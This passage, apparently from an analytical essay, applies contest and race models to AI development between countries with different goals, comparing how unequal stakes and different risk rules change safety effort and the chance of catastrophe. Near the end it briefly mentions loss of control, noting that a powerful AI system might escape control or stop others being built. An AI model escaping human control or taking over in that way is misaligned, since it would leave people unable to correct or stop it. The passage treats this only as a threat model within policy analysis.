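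The larger of the two efforts matters as well as the total, because one very hasty competitor may be enough to cause a disaster. In the lottery, the larger effort hardly changes between the equal pair and the unequal one, going from 12.5 to 12.8, but this is partly an accident of the numbers chosen. With the average stake held at 50, it rises to 14.8 when one stake is about twice the other, then falls as the gap widens, reaching 8.1 when the stakes are 90 and 10. A moderate difference in goals can therefore make the more eager country try harder than either would in an equal race, even as the total falls.

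In the all-pay contest, the more eager country's average effort falls at every step, from 25 to 10, with no such hump. Because both sides choose their effort at random, the higher of the two efforts is somewhat greater on average, but it also falls steeply, from 33.3 to 10.8.

Unequal stakes also change the effect of decisiveness. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, and the equal pair fits that pattern. With stakes of 50 and 50, total effort is 12.5 when *γ* is one half, 25 in the lottery and 50 in the all-pay contest. With stakes of 80 and 20, the total rises from 11.1 to 16 and then falls to 12.5. Greater decisiveness makes each unit of effort more valuable up to a point, but beyond that it mostly discourages the less eager country, which sees trying as hopeless.

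By these formulas, the lottery produces more total effort than the all-pay contest once one stake is more than about 2.4 times the other. A winner-take-all race between a frontier country and a diffusion country may still be unsafe, because effort stays low only while the diffusion country's stake does. That stake could rise, since a country might start to worry about losing when a race is highly decisive.

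### Caps, exits and extra competitors

Earlier work found that a cap on spending in an all-pay contest can even increase the total that two lobbyists spend. *Lottery versus All-Pay Auction Models of Lobbying* (Fang, 2002) shows that this can't happen in the lottery model.

Suppose a treaty caps the frontier and diffusion countries' efforts at 9 each. In the all-pay contest, the frontier country can no longer outspend its rival, so the diffusion country has an even chance of a prize worth 20 if it also spends 9. Both countries therefore always spend 9, and total effort rises from 12.5 to 18. The cap would have to be below 6.25 to reduce the total. In the lottery, the same cap cuts the frontier country's effort from 12.8 to 9. The diffusion country raises its own from 3.2 to 4.4, but the total still falls from 16 to 13.4. Anyone designing a limit on computing power would want to know which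 contest better describes the race, because a loose cap could lead a country that had nearly given up to compete harder.

Fang also shows that the *exclusion principle*, by which removing the strongest contestant can increase total effort, doesn't carry over to the lottery. Suppose a frontier country with a stake of 80 faces two diffusion countries with stakes of 20. If the frontier country leaves the race, total effort in the all-pay contest rises from at most 12.5 to 20, because the remaining two are evenly matched. In the lottery, total effort falls from 17.8 to 10.

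Competitors with low stakes may also never enter. Hillman and Riley use this to explain why many lobbying contests have few active groups, and why those groups spend so little compared with what they could win. In the all-pay contest with three different stakes, the competitor with the lowest stake makes no effort.

*Incentive Design in Competitive Resource Allocation* (Díaz-García, Paarporn and Marden, 2026) solves the lottery for any number of competitors with unequal stakes and unequal costs of effort. When costs are equal, the solution implies that a third competitor enters only if its stake is larger than the total effort the other two would make without it. Against rivals with stakes of 80 and 50, a country needs a stake above 30.8, so the diffusion country, with a stake of 20, would stay out. Against two frontier countries with stakes of 80 each, it would need a stake above 40.

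Díaz-García and colleagues then let a coordinator choose the stakes. The coordinator wants one of its subordinates, no matter which, to beat an outside opponent, and it doesn't count their effort as a loss. It can't command them, but it can tell each one how much the prize is worth, as long as the reported values are consistent with the prize it has to share out. A government with two national labs and a foreign competitor is in roughly this position.

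Their best policy is to report a higher value to the subordinate with higher costs, with the reported values proportional to the square roots of the costs. In one of their examples, the opponent's effort costs 9 per unit, the subordinates' efforts cost 10 and 3, and the prize is worth 1 to the coordinator. If both subordinates hear the true value, their side wins 82 percent of the time. If the subordinate with a cost of 10 hears 1.44 and the other hears 0.79, their side wins 91 percent of the time. The opponent's effort falls by almost half, but total effort in the contest rises by about 11 percent. Unequal stakes can therefore increase total effort when somebody chooses them to offset unequal costs, so the calming effect in the table doesn't always hold. *Generalized Multidimensional Contests with Asymmetric Players* (Fan, Kuang and Lu, 2026) extends the theory of unequal costs to contests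 on several dimensions, which becomes relevant when there is a second prize.

### What people do in laboratory contests

These predictions assume that competitors work out their best choices correctly and expect their rivals to do the same. Economists have tested that assumption by having people compete for money, in contests without the shared catastrophe that experiments on AI races add. *A survey of experimental research on contests, all-pay auctions and tournaments* (Dechenaux, Kovenock and Sheremeta, 2015) reports that participants in lottery contests tend to spend more than the equilibrium amount, though the same isn't always true of all-pay contests between two people. The lottery totals in the table may therefore underestimate what people would spend, even if the comparisons between them hold.

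The evidence on discouragement is mixed. The rescaling rule, which Baye and colleagues also use, implies that a competitor that cares less about the prize should behave like one with less ability.

People seem to respond differently to different kinds of inequality. In *Inequality and Competitive Effort*, Fallucchi, Ramalingam and colleagues ran two-player lottery contests in which the players had unequal resources, abilities or possible outcomes. Total effort was highest with unequal abilities, because the disadvantaged players reacted very aggressively, which they didn't do under the other kinds of inequality.

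A country with a diffusion goal cares less about being first. This resembles unequal outcomes more than unequal abilities, so the experiment gives no particular reason to expect that country to respond with defiance. The theory predicts that a country with less ability, such as one that lacks advanced chips, will also be discouraged, but such a country may well fight harder.

People who have fallen behind don't give up as readily as the theory predicts. *Feedback in Dynamic Contests* (2025) reports an experiment with two rounds of bidding, in which one player could enter the second round with a head start. Large head starts lowered second-round bids, though by less than the equilibrium predicts, and small ones raised them. Players also tended to bid more in the second round if they had spent more in the first, even though that money was gone, and this tendency was stronger among those who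 were behind. A government that has spent heavily on a national lab might likewise keep racing after its stake no longer justifies the cost.

March and Sahm (2016), in *Asymmetric Discouragement in Asymmetric Contests*, compared people's effort in lottery contests against equal, stronger and weaker opponents. Participants tried less hard against a stronger opponent than against an equal, as the theory predicts, but they tried just as hard against a weaker one. This second result, about the stronger side, is the most important for a race between unequal goals. March and Sahm explain it with disappointment aversion, a dislike of results that fall short of expectations.

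In theory, a competitor should ease off at least as noticeably against a rival with a smaller stake as against one with a larger stake. A competitor with a stake of 50 makes an effort of 12.5 against an equal, 11.8 against a rival with a stake of 80, and 10.2 against one with a stake of 20. If real competitors don't ease off against rivals with smaller stakes, the frontier country would keep up the effort of 20 that it makes against another frontier country, instead of dropping to 12.8, and the diffusion country's best reply would be to make no effort at all. Total effort would still be lower than the 25 of two countries with stakes of 50, but it would all come from the frontier country, which would be racing 60 percent harder than either of those two.

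## Adding a shared catastrophe: whose goal sets the level of safety

A country's goal can affect the risk of catastrophe only if the country's choices do. Models of AI races make different assumptions about whose choices affect the risk, and each assumption is a *risk rule*. Suppose two labs each build a powerful AI system, one with a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and the other with a 5 percent chance.

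- If only the winner's system matters and both labs are equally likely to win, the chance of catastrophe is 12.5 percent.
- If the most reckless lab sets the risk, it is 20 percent. This fits a case in which both systems would fail for the same reason, so the safer one never fails unless the other does too.
- If the systems fail independently and either failure is enough, it is 24 percent.

If the more careful lab makes its system perfectly safe, the risk falls from 12.5 to 10 percent when only the winner's system matters, and from 24 to 20 percent when failures are independent. The risk stays at 20 percent when the most reckless lab sets it.

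*System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004) makes a similar distinction for computer systems, whose reliability may depend on everyone's total effort, the lowest individual effort or the highest. The usual problem is free riding. If reliability depends on total effort, the person who gains most from it relative to its cost does all the work. In an AI race, the participants also compete for a prize.

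### When only the winner's safety matters

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build the first AI. Each team has a fixed *capability* *c* and chooses a level of *safety* *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for total safety. Its *score* is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The other teams' precautions don't affect these probabilities.

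A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity.

Armstrong and colleagues give all teams the same enmity and mention unequal enmity as a possible refinement. The calculation below extends their model to unequal enmity for two teams that both know the size of the leader's lead.

Call the lead *Δ*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake it only by choosing a safety level below *s* − *Δ*, so overtaking is worth slightly less than *s* − *Δ* to the follower. Letting the leader win is worth *s*·(1 − *e*), where *e* is the follower's enmity. The follower has no reason to overtake as long as

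*s*·(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − *Δ*, or *s* ≤ *Δ*/*e*.

The leader therefore chooses *s* = *Δ*/*e*, or total safety if its lead is larger than the follower's enmity. With a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety is 0.25 if the follower's enmity is 0.8, 0.5 if it is 0.4, and 1 if it is 0.2.

The leader's own enmity has dropped out. Suppose the follower's enmity is 0.8, so that the leader chooses a safety level of 0.25 and expects a payoff of 0.25. If the leader took more care, the follower would win with a safety level of about 0.05. Even a leader that didn't mind losing would then expect only 0.05, because the follower's system would be so dangerous. (The model also has less safe equilibria, in which the follower is so careless that it would regret winning. The formula gives the safest one.)

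Enmity is the stake divided by the difference between victory and catastrophe. Suppose a catastrophe is worth 0 to both the frontier country and the diffusion country. With their earlier payoffs, the frontier country's enmity is 80/100, or 0.8, and the diffusion country's is 20/60, or about 0.33. With a lead of 0.2, the four possible pairings give these results:

| Leader | Follower | Leader's safety | Chance of catastrophe |
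|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Frontier | 0.25 | 75% |
| Diffusion | Frontier | 0.25 | 75% |
| Frontier | Diffusion | 0.6 | 40% |
| Diffusion | Diffusion | 0.6 | 40% |

A race between one country of each type is therefore much safer when the frontier country is ahead. If both countries had the average enmity of 0.57, the risk would be 65 percent. With unequal goals, the risk is lower than that if the diffusion country follows and higher if it leads. In this model, persuading the leader to care less about winning would not make the race safer, but reassuring the follower could make it much safer. The size of the lead matters just as much, since copying that halves the lead also halves the leader's safety.

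A worse catastrophe makes this race safer. If catastrophe is worth −100 instead of 0, the frontier country's enmity falls from 0.8 to 0.4, and a leader with a frontier rival raises its safety from 0.25 to 0.5. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* found no such deterrent effect, because a firm in its model faces the same danger whoever deploys first. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the follower can win only by building a more dangerous system than the leader's, so it has a reason to hold back.

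In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe model states that can wait until they know how to use a technology more safely. They too find that the follower's hostility matters. A moderately hostile follower uses the risky technology only if it catches up, while a highly hostile one will cut corners when it is close behind.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives some support for worrying about followers. People's unsafe choices depended mainly on the history of play and their position in the race. Neither their measured attitudes to risk nor whether the maximum risk was 60 or 90 percent significantly predicted those choices. The risk was private, though, so the experiment is weaker evidence of how people treat a danger they share.

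#### When nobody knows who is ahead

The leader's goal has no effect on the level of safety only because both teams know the size of the lead. Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know only that each team's capability, including their own, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and *μ*. Two teams with the same enmity then choose a safety level of *μ*/(2*e*), if that is less than 1.

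With *μ* = 0.4, the risk is again 75 percent for two frontier countries and 40 percent for two diffusion countries. Extending the model to one country of each type gives safety levels of 0.37 for the frontier country and 0.42 for the diffusion country. Both countries' goals now affect the combined risk, which is 61 percent, a little below the 65 percent for two countries with the average enmity. The diffusion country takes much less care than it would against a rival like itself, because it doesn't want to let a more careless country win.

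Knowing about capabilities increases the danger in this model. If *μ* = 0.4 and both teams have an enmity of 0.5, the risk is 60 percent when neither team knows any capabilities, 82 percent when each knows only its own, and 73 percent when both know both capabilities. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to stay competitive, and so does a leader that knows its rival is close.

#### Making a rival's victory less bad

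The follower's enmity may not be fixed. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a windfall clause to the model, under which the firms promise to donate part of any enormous profits from AI to good causes. This narrows the gap between winning and losing.

If firms pledge half the prize and value the donations as highly as their own winnings, an enmity of 0.8 has the same effect as one of 0.4. With a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety doubles from 0.25 to 0.5. If the firms instead see the donations as 40 percent as bad as a disaster, the effective enmity is 0.5 and safety rises only to 0.4. Safety therefore depends on which causes the firms choose as well as how much they pledge. For countries with different goals, it matters most whether the *follower* likes what the leader has promised to share. A frontier country that mainly fears subordination may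 not be reassured by cheap access to its rival's AI.

### When the most reckless competitor sets the risk

Polborn assumes a danger threshold at an unknown level. Each player decides how loosely to restrain its technology. Looser restraints make the technology stronger, but if any player crosses the threshold, everyone suffers the catastrophe. The risk *R* therefore depends only on the loosest restraints anyone chooses.

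A player gets −1 in a catastrophe, 0 if it loses safely and *π* if it wins safely. Its *valuation* *π* is thus its stake divided by the loss it would suffer in going from second place to a catastrophe. A valuation of 0.5 corresponds to an enmity of one third. If the player's chance of winning is *P*, it expects

(1 − *R*)·*P*·*π* − *R*.

All players choose the same level of restraint, even if their valuations differ. A player that is stricter than its most reckless rival can loosen its restraints to improve its chance of winning without increasing the risk of catastrophe. It therefore keeps loosening them until it matches that rival, after which loosening them further would increase the risk.

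At that common level, the player with the highest valuation has the most to gain by loosening safety further. If loosening isn't worthwhile for that player, it isn't worthwhile for anyone else, so the other players' valuations have no effect on the safest equilibrium.

Polborn works out an example in which the risk rises in proportion to the looseness of the restraints. With two evenly matched players and a decisiveness of 3, a player that makes its technology 1 percent stronger raises its chance of winning by about 0.75 percentage points. It also makes the risk 1 percent higher than it was, for example 20.2 percent instead of 20. A catastrophe would cost the player 1 plus the *π*/2 it expects from the contest. The gain and the cost balance when

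(1 − *R*)·¾·*π* = *R*·(1 + *π*/2),

where *π* is the higher of the two valuations. Solving for *R* gives these results:

| Valuations of the two players | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 23.1% |
| 0.1 and 0.5 | 23.1% |
| 0.3 and 0.3 | 16.4% |
| 0.1 and 0.1 | 6.7% |

Replacing one of two eager countries with a much less eager one doesn't reduce the risk. Suppose the less eager country, with a valuation of 0.1, kept the restraints it would choose against a rival like itself, while the other country chose its own equilibrium level. The less eager country would win only about 2 percent of the time, and the risk would still be 23.1 percent.

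Unequal goals also raise the risk when the average is held the same, from 16.4 percent to 23.1 percent. In contests without a catastrophe, by contrast, unequal stakes reduced total effort because the less eager side gave up. No one gives up in Polborn's model because loosening restraints carries no direct penalty.

The risk can be large even when the prize is small. If both valuations are 0.1, the prize is worth a tenth as much as the loss from a catastrophe. Raising decisiveness from 3 to 30 still increases the risk from 6.7 to 42 percent, because at the higher level a slight advantage nearly guarantees winning.

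#### Why more than one level of danger is possible

The percentages in the table are for the safest equilibrium. Maximal recklessness is always an equilibrium too, because no player can reduce the danger by tightening only its own restraints. In the numerical example, every common level of recklessness between these two is also an equilibrium. Two countries could be stuck at a risk of 50 percent even though both would prefer 23.1 percent.

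Polborn cites the economist Jack Hirshleifer's argument that players in games like this will naturally settle on the best equilibrium. If they move one after another, only the best equilibrium remains. I find this argument more convincing for players that can observe each other's restraint than for governments with secret programs. A government that expects the worst from its rival has no reason to hold back, so if both governments expect the worst, they could prove each other right.

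#### Why two competitors are the worst case

With a highest valuation of 0.5 and a decisiveness of 3, the risk is 23.1 percent for two developers, 22.2 for three, 17.9 for five and 11.4 for ten. A lone developer would take no risk. Polborn's result that two developers are the worst case holds when valuations are no higher than 1.

Armstrong and colleagues' model shows the opposite pattern when nobody knows anyone's capability. With an enmity of 0.5 and *μ* = 0.4, the risk rises from 60 percent for two teams to 84 percent for five. Much of the difference comes from the models' risk rules. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, as in the earlier example with ten firms, a team's safety counts only if it wins, so it has less reason to be careful as the field grows. In Polborn's model, a player's own recklessness can kill it whether or not it would have won, so adding players doesn't weaken its reason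 to be careful in the same way.

Adding a competitor helps only if the newcomer isn't much more eager than the others. Two countries with valuations of 0.1 face a risk of 6.7 percent. If a third country joins with a valuation of 0.5, the risk rises to 22.2 percent.

#### When recklessness costs money

A powerful and dangerous system can also require a large investment, not just looser rules. Polborn discusses this case but does not fully solve it. Players with similar valuations would still choose the same level, but a player with a considerably lower valuation might stay behind.

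Suppose, for example, that decisiveness is 1 and each increase in risk adds twice as much to a player's investment costs as to its direct expected losses from catastrophe.

| Valuations | Risk if recklessness is free | Risk if it is costly |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 9.1% | 3.7% |
| 0.1 and 0.5 | 9.1% | 2.7% |
| 0.3 and 0.3 | 6.1% | 2.3% |

The less eager country's goal now has some effect, because that country invests less, which makes the contest less close and gives its rival less reason to take risks. Unequal valuations are still slightly more dangerous than equal ones with the same average. Maximal recklessness may also stop being an equilibrium, since a country can save money by investing less.

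Fudenberg and Koh use a related rule in a race that unfolds over time. The risk depends on how far the more capable firm has moved beyond a safety threshold, which rises steadily as safety knowledge improves. A follower can therefore catch up without adding to the risk. In the equilibrium they call pacing, the follower catches up while the leader advances to a chosen distance beyond the threshold and waits. Their firms have identical goals. If the goals differed, the leader's would probably matter a great deal until the follower caught up, unlike in Armstrong and colleagues' model with a known lead. We therefore can't tell whether a country's goal matters just from knowing that it is ahead.

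### When everyone's risks combine

In the safety-step example, every step skipped by either country adds to the danger. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, build a fuller model of this kind. Each player buys computing power at a price *r* per unit and divides it between performance, *X*ₚ, and safety, *X*ₛ. The results are

*p* = *B*·*X*ₚ^*β* and *s* = *A*·*X*ₛ^*α*·*p*^(−*θ*).

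*A* and *B* measure how productive the player is, and *α* and *β* measure how quickly safety and performance grow with computing power. The exponent *θ* represents the *safety tax*, the extra resources needed to make a system safe. When *θ* is positive, a more capable system is harder to make safe.

The number *s* gives the odds that a player avoids causing a disaster, so the probability is *s*/(1 + *s*). Multiplying the players' probabilities gives *σ*, the chance that nobody causes one. If *q* is a player's share of total performance, and therefore its chance of winning, and *d* is its loss in a disaster, it expects

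*σ*·*q* − (1 − *σ*)·*d* − *r*·(*X*ₛ + *X*ₚ).

Suppose a player devotes 4 units of computing power to performance and 4 to safety, with *A* = 10, *B* = 1 and *α* = *β* = ½. If *θ* = ½, the player has a 93 percent chance of avoiding disaster, and quadrupling both amounts raises this to 95 percent. If *θ* = 2, the same increase lowers the chance from 83 to 71 percent, because the added performance raises the risk more than the added safety work reduces it. Jensen and colleagues find that, for identical players, more expensive computing power improves safety only if *θ* is greater than *α*/*β*.

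#### A smaller stake doesn't always mean a safer system

Winning is worth 1 to every player in the published model. To extend the model to unequal goals, suppose one country has a stake of 1.3 and another 0.7. Let *d* = 1, *r* = 0.1 and *θ* = ½, and keep the other values from the example.

| Country's stake | Units spent on performance | Units spent on safety | Chance of causing no disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
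| 1.3 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 89.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 90.0% |

The less eager country builds a weaker system but also spends less on safety, and the two effects almost cancel out. The combined risk is 19.2 percent, compared with 19.6 percent if both stakes are 1, 20.0 percent if both are 1.3, and 18.9 percent if both are 0.7. With these numbers, each country's goal affects the risk only slightly. A diffusion goal could therefore slow a country down without making its system noticeably safer.

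#### Helping the more careful side

Jensen and colleagues find that helping whichever competitor cares more about safety can backfire. They test this by giving one player cheaper computing power.

When two players are identical except that one expects a greater loss from a disaster, subsidizing the *less* worried player is better for safety under many parameter values. If the more worried player gets the subsidy, its rival falls behind and reduces safety to keep up, and the worried player may not be able to compensate by being more careful. If the less worried player gets the subsidy, its more comfortable lead lets it be more careful, and its more worried rival is reluctant to respond by reducing safety.

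They find something similar when players disagree about how hard safety is to achieve. Helping a player that is only somewhat more safety-conscious often makes things worse. Helping one that is *much* more safety-conscious is reliably better than helping its rival if only the winner can cause a disaster, but not if everyone's risks combine. These findings come from solving the model for many combinations of parameters, so they aren't proven to hold in general.

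Under the rescaling rule, a country with a smaller stake resembles one that fears disaster more and faces higher costs. An ally might therefore want to send chips to a diffusion country to strengthen the safer side. That could backfire if the chips put more pressure on a frontier rival without taking it out of the race.

A very large subsidy, by contrast, brings the risk close to zero, whichever player gets it. That player gets computing power so cheaply that its rivals can barely compete, and it can spend generously on safety. But this result requires that players want performance only to win. It is least secure when a country wants better AI for its own economy, which seems the most peaceful goal, because that country might spend the subsidy on more capability.

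#### When staying out reduces the danger

The risk rule can also change whether a competitor should build at all. In the earlier example of firms that build AGI at an expected loss, winning was worth 100, every firm lost 400 in a catastrophe, and the risk of catastrophe was 25 percent. That risk depended only on the winner's system, so a firm whose rival was building was better off building too.

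If two firms' systems can instead fail independently, each with a probability of 25 percent, the second firm to build raises the total risk from 25 to 44 percent. With an even chance of winning, its expected payoff is about −147 if it builds and −100 if it stays out, so it stays out.

The blog post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* assumes that only the winner's system matters, but it notes a similar change when a loser's system can also cause a catastrophe. If the risk is high enough, pausing becomes each side's best choice whatever the other does. The argument "if we don't build it, they will" is therefore weaker when a second system adds to the danger.

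One lab's restraint may still have a limited effect. In Gan's model, three identical labs racing at full speed have a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, and each contributes a third of the accumulated hazard. If one lab stopped contributing and the others changed nothing, the chance would still be 60 percent.

### Which rule fits which danger

The table summarizes the worked examples. Its last column gives the result of the same-average comparison.

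| Risk rule | Whose goal matters | Effect of unequal goals |
|---|---|---|
| Only the winner's safety counts, and both sides know the lead | The follower's | Safer if the frontier country leads, more dangerous if it follows |
| Only the winner's safety counts, and nobody knows who is ahead | Both | Slightly safer |
| The most reckless competitor sets the risk, and recklessness is free | The most eager competitor's | More dangerous |
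| The most reckless competitor sets the risk, and recklessness is costly | Mainly the most eager competitor's | Slightly more dangerous |
| Everyone's risks combine | Everyone's | Almost none |

For *loss of control*, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, whose safety matters depends largely on what the first very powerful system can do. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* assumes that this system could defeat any later system or prevent anyone from building one, in which case only the winner's safety would matter. Otherwise, a careless competitor that finishes later is still a danger even if the winner is safe. Systems still in development may also escape control before anyone has won.

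Once several systems can cause a catastrophe, the total risk depends on whether they would fail for the same reason. Labs that use similar training methods may share a flaw that appears above some level of capability. The most reckless lab would then determine most of the risk, as in Polborn's model. If each lab makes its own mistakes, the risks combine. Real labs probably have some flaws in common and some of their own, so I expect the true risk to lie between these two cases.

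The assumption that the most reckless competitor sets the level of safety fits *misuse* better. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon doesn't need the best AI system, only a poorly guarded one that is capable enough. Even excellent safeguards on the leader's system offer little protection if another developer releases a system like that. But a very weak system adds little danger, however few safeguards it has. The competitor that matters is therefore the least careful one whose system is capable enough to help do the harm, and a follower may become relevant only when it reaches that capability.

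The harms from accidents in ordinary use are more likely to add up. A hospital system and a power-grid controller can fail separately, and one country's careful testing doesn't make another's software safer. Many of these accidents mainly harm the country that causes them, which gives it a reason to prevent them even without an agreement. But a false alarm in one country's military system could start a war with another country that harms both.

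The number of accidents also depends on how widely each country uses AI. A diffusion country may have a less capable system than its rival but run it in ten times as many places. Even if each use is half as likely to cause an accident, the country would have five times as many accidents as its rival.

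## Two prizes at once: frontier capability and wide use

The race models so far gave the two countries different stakes in a single prize, but frontier capability and wide use may be separate prizes. A country can own the most capable system but hardly use AI in its hospitals and factories, while another can use less capable systems throughout its economy. Most governments probably want both, in different proportions. If the two countries' priorities differ enough, each may get most of what it wants without competing hard for it.

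### Contests over several prizes

Game theorists study such problems with the *Colonel Blotto game*, in which two commanders divide their troops among several battlefields. In one version, the larger force on a battlefield always wins it. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in the Lottery Colonel Blotto Game* (Liu, Ni and colleagues, 2024) studies a version in which each battlefield is a lottery, so the larger force is more likely to win but not certain to. Troops sent to one battlefield can't fight on another, so each commander shifts troops until one more would add the same value on any battlefield.

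*Multi-Item Contests* (Robson, 2005) shows that when both players place the same values on the prizes, each divides its resources in proportion to those values. If the frontier is worth 80 to both countries and wide use is worth 20, both put 80 percent of their racing effort into the frontier, however rich or poor they are. If the frontier becomes more valuable, both put less effort into wide use, even though wide use is worth as much as before.

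Liu and colleagues say nobody has found a general formula for players who value the prizes differently. They do find cases in which both players gain if one commits to how it will divide its troops before the other chooses.

Two parties that disagree on every issue can still both benefit from having different priorities. *A simple mechanism for resolving conflict* describes a system in which each party gets a fixed number of votes to spread over several issues, so it can concentrate them on the issues it cares about most and give way on the rest. In laboratory experiments, participants came close to the total benefit that the theory predicts. The experiments did not include a risk that could kill both parties, so the result supports only the idea that people learn to concentrate their effort.

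The two prizes may not stay separate, though. Fan and colleagues model firms that compete on several technologies for a single research prize, awarded on their overall record of wins. Suppose allies and investors care only about which country is ahead in AI overall, and call it a draw if one leads in capability and the other in use. Winning either front is then worth half the prize to each country. A government that privately cares only about wide use would still have to compete on frontier capability.

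### An example with two prizes and safety

The following example is an illustration, not a published model. Each country divides one unit of resources among frontier work, deployment and safety. The chance of no catastrophe, *S*, is the average of the two countries' safety shares. Each country wins part of each prize in proportion to its effort, and its payoff is *S* times the value of what it wins.

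Suppose first that both countries value each prize at 50. They make the same choices, so each wins half of both prizes, worth 50 points in all. If a country moves a little of its resources from safety to frontier work, two things happen:

- Its share of the frontier prize grows. When both countries put *f* into frontier work, each extra unit adds 1/(4*f*) to the share, which is worth *S*·50/(4*f*) points.
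- The chance of no catastrophe falls by half a unit for each unit moved, because it is an average over two countries. With 50 points at risk, that costs 25 points per unit.

The country stops moving resources when the gain equals the loss, which happens at *f* = *S*/2. The same reasoning gives *S*/2 for deployment. Each country therefore puts a share *S* of its resources into racing and leaves 1 − *S* for safety. Since both countries choose the same safety share, that share also equals *S*. So *S* = 1 − *S*, and the chance of no catastrophe is 0.50.

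Now let one country value the frontier at 80 and wide use at 20, while the other values them at 20 and 80. Call the frontier country's frontier effort *a* and its deployment effort *b*. The diffusion country does the reverse. For the frontier country, the last unit of effort must earn as much in one contest as in the other:

80·*b*/(*a* + *b*)² = 20·*a*/(*a* + *b*)², so *a* = 4*b*.

The country wins 80 percent of the frontier prize and 20 percent of the wide-use prize, worth 64 + 4 = 68 points. Taking a unit away from safety now loses the country 68/2 = 34 points, while putting that unit into frontier work gains *S*·80·*b*/(5*b*)², or 3.2·*S*/*b*. The loss and gain are equal when *b* = 0.094·*S* and *a* = 0.376·*S*. Racing takes up about 0.47·*S*, so 1 − *S* = 0.47·*S* and the chance of no catastrophe is 0.68.

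| Values of frontier and wide use | Frontier effort | Deployment effort | Safety share | Chance of no catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both countries 50 and 50 | 0.25 each | 0.25 each | 0.50 each | 0.50 |
| Both countries 80 and 20 | 0.40 each | 0.10 each | 0.50 each | 0.50 |
| Both countries 20 and 80 | 0.10 each | 0.40 each | 0.50 each | 0.50 |
| One 80 and 20, the other 20 and 80 | 0.256 and 0.064 | 0.064 and 0.256 | 0.68 each | 0.68 |

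Two countries that want the same thing get a chance of 0.50, whatever it is. Only wanting different things helps, raising each country's payoff from 25 points to about 46.

Economists who study armed conflict use a similar model, called "guns versus butter". *Economics of Conflict* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2007) describes two sides that divide their resources between weapons and useful production, and then fight over everything they have produced. Production corresponds to safety here, since both sides need it and each would rather leave it to the other. Two equal sides with a decisiveness of 1 put half their resources into weapons, just as the countries with equal values put half into racing. If decisiveness falls to one half, the two sides put only a third into weapons.

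In the same model, if one side has 1.4 units of resources and the other has 0.6, both still spend 0.5 on weapons, as long as they are equally good at producing. If the model is applied to two countries that value the prizes equally, the poorer one would spend five-sixths of its resources on racing and keep only 0.1 units for safety.

### Why the risk falls, and when it doesn't

Opposed priorities lower the risk for two reasons. First, the countries compete less directly. If a country with equal values puts 1 percent more effort into both contests, it gains another 0.25 points. With opposed values, it gains only 0.16, because it already has most of the prize it wants and little interest in the other. Second, each country has more to lose in a catastrophe, 68 points instead of 50.

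Changing only the directness of the rivalry would raise the chance of no catastrophe from 0.50 to 0.61, while changing only the amount at risk would raise it to 0.58. Weaker rivalry accounts for about three-fifths of the combined improvement, whichever change is made first.

But the frontier country doesn't reduce its frontier work. Its effort there is 0.256, compared with 0.250 when both countries value the prizes equally. The extra safety effort comes almost entirely from deployment, which the country has largely left to its rival. A milder difference in priorities leads to more frontier work. If each country values its favorite prize at two-thirds of the total and the other at one-third, the more frontier-minded one puts 0.30 into frontier work, and the chance of avoiding catastrophe is only 0.56.

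The gain therefore depends on the risk rule. Suppose that only the fastest developer can cause a catastrophe, and that its chance of avoiding one is its safety effort divided by the sum of its safety and frontier efforts. With the efforts in the table, that chance rises from 67 percent with equal values to 73 percent with opposed ones, a gain of 6 points instead of 18. These figures are only a guide, because the countries would choose somewhat different efforts under this rule. If risk depended only on the pace of frontier work, opposed values would bring no gain over equal ones.

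Replacing one of two frontier countries with a diffusion country does slow the frontier. With two frontier countries, the fastest developer puts 0.40 into frontier work, and by the same measure its chance of avoiding catastrophe is 56 percent.

A more serious problem is that wide use requires capable AI. Suppose that half the value of the wide-use prize goes to whoever wins the frontier, perhaps because customers prefer the best system. The frontier country then acts as if the prizes were worth 90 and 10, and the diffusion country as if they were worth 60 and 40. Solving the example again gives these results:

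| Share of the wide-use prize that follows the frontier | Frontier country's frontier effort | Diffusion country's frontier effort | Chance of no catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.256 | 0.064 | 0.68 |
| Half | 0.432 | 0.288 | 0.56 |
| All | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

When half the prize depends on frontier capability, two-thirds of the safety gain disappears, and the diffusion country puts more than twice as much into frontier work as into deployment. I think this is the most important weakness of the two-prize argument, because a country's stated goal matters less than whether it can reach that goal without leading in capability.

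### When nobody competes for the same prize

The example is too optimistic about a race in which one country cares only about the frontier and the other only about wide use. It predicts perfect safety, because each country could win its prize with almost no effort and put the rest of its effort into preventing a catastrophe. But countries in the example hurry only to beat each other. Real countries also want AI's benefits soon, and in the safety-step example, two countries with that wish skipped too many steps even without a contest.

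Gan models three AI labs instead of countries to estimate how much of this problem remains without a contest. The model covers a *takeoff period*, which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to use to make its AI models more capable. A slower lab has more time to learn about safety before its models reach each new level of capability.

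| Arrangement | Share of computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Labs compete, but each counts all the risk it adds | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Labs choose separately, prize by lottery | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule for all labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

(The 37 months follow from the paper's formula for arrival dates.)

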